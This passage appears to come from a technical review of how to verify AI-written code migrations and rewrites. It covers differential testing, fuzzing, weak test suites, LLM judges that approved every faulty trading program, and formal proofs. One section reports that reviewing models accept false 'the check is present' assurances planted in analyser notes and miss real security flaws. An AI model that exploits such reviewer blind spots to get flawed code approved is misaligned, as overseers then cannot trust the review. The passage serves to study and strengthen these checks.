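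| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 0.575 | 8.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 95.5% | 0.420 | 4.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 63.5% | 0.181 | 0.5% | 61.5% |

Qwen2.5-Coder had fewer silent failures than Claude Haiku only because more of its programs crashed. For Opus 5.5, the remaining 15% of programs differed from the reference on at least one bar but stayed above the threshold of 0.9. That threshold is a convention, and GPT-5.4-mini's silent failure rate on all 800 tasks rose from 65.5% with a threshold of 0.8 to 84.0% with one of 0.99.

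Some of the mistakes were tiny. A breakout strategy might buy when the price rises above its highest level in the last 20 bars. Some programs counted the current bar among those 20, so the price could never exceed the maximum and they never bought. Others recalculated the stop (the price at which a program sells to limit a loss) from the latest price on every bar instead of from the purchase price, so it moved with the market.

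A low ActionMatch does not necessarily mean that the program contains many errors, because one mistimed sale can change every later trade. The consequences can still be large. On the 800 tasks, the returns of GPT-5.4-mini's programs differed from those of the references by a median of 4.4% of the starting capital.

The models usually understood which strategy the description meant. In a second test, three of them chose the strategy's building blocks from a menu before writing the program, and they filled in about 94% of the details correctly. But even when the model had identified every detail, 79.2% of the 1,767 programs that ran failed silently. A reviewer that checks only whether the model understood the task would miss most of these failures.

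### A judge that reads the code

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a model could find the silent failures by reading the code. They used a judge from *QuantCode-Bench* (Khoroshilov, Chernysh and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 400 trading tasks, and gave the judge each description and the program that Opus 5.5 or GPT-5.4-mini had written for it.

The judge approved all 363 programs it reviewed, including all 55 of Opus 5.5's silent failures and 120 of GPT-5.4-mini's. It did not review another 26 of GPT-5.4-mini's programs because the money ran out. The false acceptance rate was 100% and the false rejection rate was 0%, so Youden's J was 0, meaning the judge's verdicts did not distinguish correct programs from faulty ones.

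However, the judge rejected all seven programs that the researchers had paired with descriptions of a different kind of strategy. Seven cases are few, but the judge could evidently recognise at least some wrong strategies. It still missed every program that implemented the right strategy with faulty code.

The prompt may explain part of this. Its criteria are whether the program uses the right indicators (quantities calculated from prices, such as moving averages), implements the main trading rules, and is a relevant attempt at the task. A program with a misplaced stop could reasonably meet all three, because none of them requires the program to make exactly the trades described.

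In the original benchmark, Khoroshilov and colleagues sent a program to the judge only if it ran on historical prices and made at least one trade. The judge rejected about one in 19 of these programs. The benchmark has no reference programs, so these results cannot show how many of the approved programs traded as described.

The judge was also weak by current standards. Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, with thinking off and a single prompt. *QuantCode Model* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as the judge for the same benchmark. Current models can read some kinds of code much more accurately. In Mahmud's tests on chip designs, as Farrag notes, eleven of twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs. A thinking model told to trace the trades might catch many of the failures that this judge approved.

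### Differential testing step by step

Wang and colleagues found the failures by differential testing, which means running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing the results. For a migrated function, a team would:

1. Choose inputs, such as pairs of numbers for a function that divides.
2. Run the old version on each input and record the result, including its type and any error.
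3. Run the new version on the same inputs, with the same starting data.
4. Compare both values and types, so that 2 and 2.0 count as different, as they did in the migration study.
5. Investigate every difference. It may be drift, but it may also come from a deliberate change, an input that the function never receives, or output that varies from run to run, such as the current time.

The third step requires the submitted code itself, which the agent in Farrag's study almost never ran because it tested its own fix instead.

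Fuzzing automatically generates large numbers of inputs. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to write the input generator. For example, the generator must produce sorted lists for a search function that works only on sorted lists. The tool checks that the generator works and that the original program accepts its inputs, and returns any errors to the model for repair. It then runs both programs on up to 1,000 different inputs, for at most a minute by default. It tracks which parts of the code each input reaches and uses this to look for inputs that reach new parts.

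Dristi and Dwyer compared this tool with three models that read the code, using 500 pairs of Python or Java programs. In half the pairs, the second program was a copy of the first with one small edit. In the other half, a person or a model had written it separately. The table shows how many pairs each method correctly flagged as behaving differently. For the separately written programs, it also shows how many of the inputs offered as proof of a difference actually produced one.

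| Method | Caught, one small edit | Caught, separately written | Valid proofs, separately written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, reading | 100% | 82% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, reading | 95% | 51% | 11% |
| DIFUZZI, running | 100% | 92% | 100% |

The models reading the code did well on small edits, perhaps because they had seen similar edits in training, as Dristi and Dwyer suggest. They did worse when the two programs looked different. Qwen2.5-Coder often correctly reported that the programs differed but gave an input on which both returned the same result. The tool cannot make that mistake, because it reports a difference only when the programs have returned different results.

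The comparison may overstate how well the models detect differences by reading code. A model counted as catching a differing pair if it rated the similarity below 100%, and Dristi and Dwyer do not report how often the models also gave such ratings to programs that behaved identically. The tool missed 8% of the differing pairs in the separately written half because it found no input that exposed the differences.

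### Choosing inputs for a division

A migration that replaces `a / b` with `int(a / b)` shows how much the inputs matter. The new expression divides and then drops the fractional part. The table compares Python 2's results with those of three possible replacements in Python 3.

| a and b | Python 2, `a / b` | Python 3, `a / b` | Python 3, `int(a / b)` | Python 3, `a // b` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
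| 5 and 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −5 and 2 | −3 | −2.5 | −2 | −3 |
| 5.0 and 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.0 |

A tester who tried only the first two rows would approve `int(a / b)`, but the third row exposes the fault. Very large numbers expose another, because `int(a / b)` first produces a decimal number that keeps only about 16 digits. Dividing 100000000000000001 by 1 therefore loses the final 1.

When both numbers are integers, `a // b` is the right replacement. But Python 2 rounds only in that case, so `a // b` is wrong in the fourth row. None of the three replacements matches Python 2 in every row, so the right choice depends on which inputs the function receives.

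Measuring test coverage would not help here, because the division is a single line and every input in the table runs it.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose that drift appears on a fraction q of all inputs and a tester draws k inputs at random. Each one misses the drift with probability 1 − q, so the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − q)^k

| Random tests | Drift on 10% of inputs | Drift on 1% of inputs | Drift on 0.1% of inputs |
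|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 21 | 11% | 81% | 98% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | under 0.01% | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% |

A tester needs about 3/q tests to have a 95% chance of finding drift that affects a fraction q of inputs. That is 300 tests for drift on 1% of inputs and 3,000 for drift on 0.1%.

The fraction q depends on how the tester chooses the inputs. `int(a / b)` goes wrong mainly when exactly one of the two numbers is negative and the division leaves a remainder. If the tester draws whole numbers between −100 and 100, nearly half of the pairs expose the fault, and ten tests will almost certainly find it. If the tester draws only from 1 to 100, q is zero and no number of tests will find it. Someone who suspects a problem with negative numbers can find it with one well-chosen test.

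### Wrong code that passes its tests

Many teams rely on an existing test suite, a fixed list of checks. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) measured how much such suites miss when a program's behaviour changes. Six models rewrote Python programs to make them simpler or faster without changing their behaviour. The researchers then ran 3,538 of the rewrites, along with the original programs, on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs each.

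The behaviour had changed in 933 rewrites (26%), ranging from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral, though newer models may do better. Of the 933, 202 still passed the existing tests. If every rewrite with unchanged behaviour also passed, about 7% of the passing rewrites behaved differently from the original. The tests therefore caught most of the changes but missed a substantial number, so a pass did not prove that the behaviour was unchanged.

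The longer test suite did not catch a larger share of the changed rewrites. One collection had 3 tests per program and missed 21.7%, while another had 21 and missed 22.4%. The programs in the second collection were more complex, so the comparison is uneven. Dristi and Dwyer also suspect that many of its tests exercise the same parts of the code. The formula assumes independent random inputs, and near-duplicate tests add much less protection.

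Weak tests also inflate the scores of coding agents. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 reported problems in real Python software, and a problem counts as solved if the agent's change to the code, called a patch, passes the tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened those tests, partly by having models write plausible but wrong patches and then write tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

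In one task, the patch had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The old test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

The new tests rejected at least one patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests that reached more of the relevant code raised that number only to 198. Adding tests aimed at the plausible but wrong patches raised it to 251.

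Sometimes a test suite does not test the change. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had three models fix bugs and add small features in software written in C in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*. For FFmpeg, a program for processing audio and video, they could run the test suite on 56 of GPT-4o's patches, and all 56 passed. Two doctoral students inspected all 75 of its FFmpeg patches and judged only 10 correct, so at least 46 of the 56 passing patches were wrong. In eight of the 75 tasks, GPT-4o had returned the code unchanged, which would pass any suite that has no test for the bug.

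### Tests that reject correct code

Stricter tests can also reject correct solutions. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of one particular solution. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the harder SWE-Bench Pro, found that some tests required details the task never mentioned, while others let incomplete fixes pass. Including tasks with unclear or misleading instructions, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

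One safeguard is to check the tests themselves. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) used an agent to strengthen 4,909 test suites that had been too loose for training coding agents, accepting a new suite only if it passed a known correct solution and failed the faulty code. A migration team could similarly check that its tests pass the old program and fail a version containing `int(a / b)`.

Even a real difference in behaviour is not always an error. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, used differential testing to compare patches that had passed the tests with the developers' own fixes, and found different behaviour in 29.6% of the patches. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged only 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong. Many bug reports allow more than one solution. A migration allows less variation because the new program should behave like the old one,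 but someone still has to look at each difference.

A team may also want more from code than correct behaviour. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, which evaluates AI models, maintainers of three of the software projects reviewed AI-written patches that had passed the tests. They would have rejected roughly half, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected human patches. Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others were just badly written, so this figure is not an error rate.

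### What execution needs

Differential testing needs an old version that still runs. A Python 2 program may depend on libraries, databases or machines that the team no longer has. Saved outputs from past runs can replace the old program, but only for the inputs that someone recorded.

Testing by execution also needs behaviour that a computer can observe and compare. DIFUZZI compares only what the programs return or print, so it would miss a migrated function that returns the right number but saves the wrong one to a file. If both programs fail on an input, DIFUZZI counts this as agreement. It compares only programs in the same language and needs Python 3.12 or later, so it could not run a Python 2 original without changes.

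The reference program must also be sound. If the old program has a bug, a faithful migration reproduces it, and a difference between the two programs may be a fix. A team has to decide whether it wants the old behaviour or the intended one. In MintEval, the reference programs are exact, but a description may allow two reasonable programs, which can make a correct one look like a silent failure. The researchers could limit this problem but not rule it out. The reference programs may also have favoured Opus 5.5, because it helped write the building blocks.

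Finally, the test inputs must resemble those the program will receive in use. Records of real use cover the common cases but may contain few rare ones, such as a refund larger than the original payment. Rare cases can be covered with generated inputs, though some of these may never occur in practice. Even two years of prices are only one sample, so a MintEval program could match its reference on every bar and still fail in a kind of market that Bitcoin did not go through in that period.

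## Reviewers given tool reports and formal proofs

Running a program shows what it does on the inputs tested. Other tools examine the code itself and can reach conclusions about untested inputs. A team can let such a tool decide whether a rewrite is sound, or pass its report to a model that decides. The choice matters because a model can misread a correct report or trust a wrong one.

Static analysis inspects code without running it. An analyser might warn that a program uses a variable before giving it a value or, in a Python 2 program, list every division that might involve two whole numbers. An analyser is sound if it never misses an error of the kind it looks for. To achieve this, it warns whenever it cannot rule the error out, so it often raises false alarms.

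*Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (Xie and Wang, 2026) defines formal verification as proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification for all possible inputs. A proof could establish, for example, that `n // 2` in Python 3 returns what `n / 2` returned in Python 2 for every integer n. Testing cannot establish this because there are infinitely many integers. But the proof is reliable only if it accurately describes how each version divides.

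### Letting the tool decide

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) presents EVIDENT, a system that filters an analyser's warnings about Android drivers. Dismissing a warning makes the strong claim that no run of the program can trigger the error. In EVIDENT, a language model finds the relevant code and builds a small setting for analysing it. A sound analyser then decides whether the error can occur there.

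In a test on 200 warnings, 40 about confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms, EVIDENT dismissed 48.8% to 63.8% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and none of the bugs. When the models made the final decision themselves, they all dismissed some real bugs.

This caution leaves people with more false alarms to check. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at the Chinese company Tencent, the best model-based methods removed 94% to 98% of false alarms, though on different warnings. EVIDENT's safety also depends partly on the model. If the setting the model builds leaves out the inputs that trigger a bug, the analyser can correctly find no error in that setting even though the bug exists.

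### Reports that models trust too readily

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested what happens when a model makes the decision and part of the analyser's report is false. The models had to say whether C and C++ functions were vulnerable. The functions came from PrimeVul, a public collection that pairs functions containing a security flaw with their repaired versions. Eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI carried out 16,572 audits on 916 pairs.

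The researchers built an analyser that wrote notes about risky operations, such as reading an item from a list. A note could give an assurance, such as that the code had already checked the item's position, or warn that it had not. The models saw the same functions with no notes, with various selections of true notes, or with false ones. False notes on vulnerable functions gave assurances that the missing check was present, while those on repaired functions warned that the newly added check was missing. Reading the function was enough to refute either kind.

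Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points for each of the two configurations tested, which could be chance. The table shows the effect, in percent, of replacing true notes about the repaired operations with false ones.

| Model | Flaws caught, true notes | Flaws caught, false assurances | Repaired functions cleared, true notes | Repaired functions cleared, false alarms |
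|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75 | 64 | 67 | 79 |
| deepseek-flash, thinking | 87 | 90 | 37 | 55 |
| deepseek-v4-pro, thinking | 97 | 83 | 29 | 32 |
| qwen-plus | 88 | 87 | 31 | 39 |

Deepseek-chat caught a share of flaws 11 points lower when given false assurances. False alarms made it more accurate, because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. In a further test, four of seven newer models also caught a significantly lower share of flaws when given false assurances, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 configurations.

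Accuracy can hide deference, since a model that calls almost everything vulnerable has little room to respond to an alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

asymmetry = (S₁ − S₀) − (V₁ − V₀)

S₀ is the share of vulnerable functions that a model calls safe when given true notes, and S₁ is the share when given false assurances. V₀ is the share of repaired functions that it calls vulnerable when given true notes, and V₁ is the share when given false alarms. The result is zero if the model follows both kinds of false note equally. It averaged 0.16 across the seven newer models (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), so on average they followed false assurances more than false alarms.

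The written answers suggest why. Deepseek-chat disputed notes containing false alarms in 80% of its answers, but disputed notes containing false assurances in only 28%. Unlike an alarm, which gives the model something to look for, an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking. Confirming that a check is absent may also be harder than finding one, as in the earlier studies of omissions. But difficulty explains only part of the gap. When the researchers asked deepseek-chat only to check the notes, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

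The prompt may have encouraged some of this trust, because it described the analysis as exact for the function's code. But it described assurances and alarms the same way, so the wording does not explain why models treated them differently. Most of the models also ran with thinking off, and the rest ran at low thinking effort.

### Whether telling the model to check helps

Instructions to check the notes did not help reliably. When the notes were false, rewording each assurance as a claim to verify raised the share of flaws that deepseek-chat caught from 64% to 82%. On 192 new pairs, the same wording raised it only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Asking the model to quote the relevant code before relying on a note raised the share by 11 points on the original functions, but this was not significant after Liu and Gao corrected for the number of methods they had tried. Printing the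 cited line of code beside each note had no effect, even though the code contradicted the false assurances.

Checking worked better in a separate request, where the model compared each note with the code. The auditing prompt then listed the refuted notes as contradicted by the code. On 300 pairs not used to develop the method, deepseek-chat caught 66% of the flaws despite false assurances, up from 54%, and lost no accuracy when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the rise from 78% to 84% was not statistically significant.

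In a migration, the risky notes are therefore the reassuring ones, such as a report that a function still returns the same type. A team should check these before giving them to a reviewing model. The team should not expect correct reports to help much either, since the true example results in Farrag's study made little difference.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A tool can also check a model's argument. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, tried this on 20 bugs in Google's internal software, in which a program used a variable that had no value yet. Another tool had already detected each bug while the program ran, so the model only had to explain it. The method had four steps:

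1. An agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash searched the code and explained the bug.
2. A model reduced the explanation to a list of relevant lines.
3. It rewrote the list as facts in a logic language, Datalog. One fact might be that a variable has no value on line 375, and another that its contents reach a different variable on line 2538.
4. A logic program checked whether the facts formed an unbroken chain from a variable without a value to the place where the program used it.

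The agent explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. Using the facts written in one attempt, the logic program proved 18 of the 88. Using the combined facts from five attempts, it proved 36, which covered 13 of the 20 bugs. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 27 proofs in a single attempt.

No invalid explanation passed. But more than half of the valid ones failed even after five attempts, so a failed proof was weak evidence that the explanation was wrong. Valid explanations usually failed because the model left out facts that its own explanation contained.

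A pass also doesn't show that the facts are true of the code, as a full proof would. Sistla and colleagues checked only that the conclusion follows from the facts. They consider it safe in practice to combine facts from several attempts. But under these rules an extra fact can only make a proof easier, so one invented fact could complete a chain that does not exist in the code.

They also tested the approach on 20 questions about whether two pieces of code were equivalent. The agent wrongly approved 6 of the 12 pairs that differed, while the formal check approved none. But the agent rejected only 2 of the 8 equivalent pairs and the check rejected 5, partly because the check treated functions with different names as different, whatever they did.

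That rule would work badly for the change in division. The check treats two expressions as equal if they have the same operator and equal inputs, so `5 / 2` in Python 2 would match `5 / 2` in Python 3 unless someone gave the two operators different names. This match would confirm M1's mistaken argument from the migration study that the behaviour was unchanged because the operator was the same.

### Proofs that two programs match

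In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked models for more complete arguments. Five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, had to prove that the two short programs in each of 200 pairs were equivalent. Each pair was written in one of two small languages invented for the study.

A model divided two programs into matching parts and stated what was true before and after each part. A checker tested whether each step was correct and whether the steps fitted together. The model could leave some claims unproved for an automatic solver to try to confirm.

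The checker accepted 56.4% of the proofs on the first attempt. When the models received its error reports and could revise their proofs, the figure rose to 79.7%. Opus 5.5 improved from 54.5% to 97.5%, partly because 58 of its first 200 responses were malformed.

The formal steps exposed gaps that ordinary explanations hid. Opus 5.5 correctly answered that two versions of a fractal-drawing program were equivalent, but its explanation claimed that certain variables always matched at the start of a loop, when one program had already reset them and the other had not. The same claim fails the formal check. The models also misjudged some individual steps, approving 27 of 411 claims that the solver had refuted (6.6%).

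An accepted proof does not necessarily show that the model understood the programs. In the first proofs by GPT-6 Luna that passed, the claims left to the solver covered 94% of the code on average. The solver also followed loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, so it could miss a difference that appeared later. Because every pair of programs was equivalent, the study cannot show how often models would try to prove equivalence when a rewrite had changed the program's behavior.

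### Drift in the formal statement

Translating a requirement into a formal language can change its meaning, as the subtraction example from TheoremForge showed. Amster and Baker (2026) warn in *claimcheck* that a model may prove less than the user asked for, and that such a proof has no value even though no check rejects it. Suppose a migrated function should match Python 2 for all whole numbers, but the formal statement covers only numbers from 1 to a million. The faulty replacement `int(a / b)` satisfies that statement but gives the wrong answer for −5 divided by 2.

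A model may also base a specification on the code when it should be based on the requirement. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines models that see both a requirement and code that may be faulty. If a model describes what the migrated code does, it may specify that 5/2 returns 2.5, and a proof would then certify the changed behavior as correct.

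*FaithformBench* (2026) distinguishes several such failures in mathematics. In "error induction", the model translates a valid argument into a false formal statement, which would lead a reviewer to reject the argument wrongly. In "silent correction", the model repairs a mistake while translating, so an invalid argument becomes a true statement. This is worse for review, because the computer then approves the repaired argument instead of checking the original.

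These changes are common enough to matter. In a small pilot reported in *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), 19% of formal versions of graduate-level mathematics had drifted from the original meaning. *ITPEval* (2026) tested translations from other proof languages into Lean. Lean accepted 74 statements by Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well formed, and an automatic check confirmed that 62 of them kept the original meaning. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the check confirmed only 37 of 84. Some of the others may also be right, because the check cannot confirm every correct translation.

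Besides a vote among models, one safeguard is round-trip translation. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had models translate Texas laws into formal language, back into English, and then into formal language again. A tool then compared the two formal versions. On a separate measure, rules that failed this comparison showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift as rules that passed.

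However, agreement between the two formal versions is weaker evidence than disagreement. If the first formal translation of a lease omits the requirement for the landlord's written consent, the English version made from it will omit it too, and the second formal version may as well. The two formal versions would then match even though both misstate the lease.

### Combining fixed checks with a model judge

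IBM faced many of these problems with a product that translates COBOL, a business programming language from the 1950s, into Java. In *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation*, Froimovich, Gal and colleagues (2025) describe how the company combines several partial checks.

| Part | Faults it should catch |
|---|---|
| Checks of the Java text | Empty output, endless repetition, code that a computer cannot parse |
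| Comparison of COBOL and Java elements | Variables that the Java no longer reads or sets, missing procedure calls, changed database or transaction commands, invented variables |
| Compilation | Undeclared names and misuse of the surrounding program |
| Execution | Different results on test inputs |
| Model judge | Changes in logic that the fixed rules do not cover |

Execution had contributed little by then, because only whole programs can be executed and the product translates one section at a time. If each section has a 90% chance of being right, a ten-section program has only about a 35% chance of being entirely right.

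Froimovich and colleagues illustrate the system with a translation containing three planted faults. The fixed checks found a wrongly accessed customer number and a wrong setting in a command that stops the program, but missed a wrong error type. The judge found only the wrong error type. It explicitly approved the wrong setting and reported a problem that did not exist. It still scored the translation 5 out of 7, or mostly accurate. One constructed example cannot show how often the checks and the judge complement each other.

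A Java translation could compute different numbers from the COBOL original and still pass all the fixed checks. Suppose the COBOL program divides 5 by 2, keeps one decimal place and gets 2.5, while the Java version divides two integers and gets 2. Both read and set the same variables, and the Java compiles, so only the judge or a test run could reveal the change.

Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Blind Spots*, later gave a checker's findings to the judges. Four judges, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, reviewed 100 COBOL programs with planted errors. Alone, they found about 45% to 63% of the known issues. With the checker's findings in the prompt, the best judge found 74.1%.

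However, when the judges saw the checker's findings, they repeated only about 45% to 70% of the issues they had found alone. The researchers defined the known issues as everything that either the checker or the unaided judge had reported, so keeping both lists would have covered 100% of them. A team that can read two reports therefore has little reason to have the model merge them, although someone still has to remove the false alarms from both.

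### What undecidability rules out

Program equivalence is undecidable, which means that no procedure can determine in finite time, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave the same. If such a procedure existed, it could be used to find out whether a given program P ever stops. It would compare a program that just returns 0 with one that runs P and then returns 0, and these are equivalent exactly when P stops. Alan Turing's work in 1936 showed that no procedure can determine this for every program.

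Froimovich and colleagues give undecidability as one reason IBM does not try to prove its translations correct. But a migration team does not need a method that works for every pair of programs. It can use translation validation, which *ForTress* (2026) describes as checking a single translation instead of proving the translator correct. Many individual pairs are easy to settle. If a function takes two whole numbers from 0 to 255 and always finishes, a computer can try all 65,536 combinations.

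Sistla and colleagues point out that using a language model does not remove the limit. Any reviewer that accepts arbitrary programs must sometimes give a wrong answer, give no answer or never finish. Designers can choose which of these to risk. A sound verifier leaves some correct rewrites unproved, while a solver that follows loops for a limited number of steps may approve a rewrite that differs from the original in later steps.

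For most migrations, the practical obstacles are more ordinary. Froimovich and colleagues also cite the large differences between COBOL and Java as an obstacle. A proof would need precise rules for both languages and for the databases and other systems that the programs call. Replacing `n / 2` with `n // 2` is easy to prove correct for integers once someone has written down how each version of Python divides. If that description is wrong, the program can return the wrong number even when the proof has no errors.
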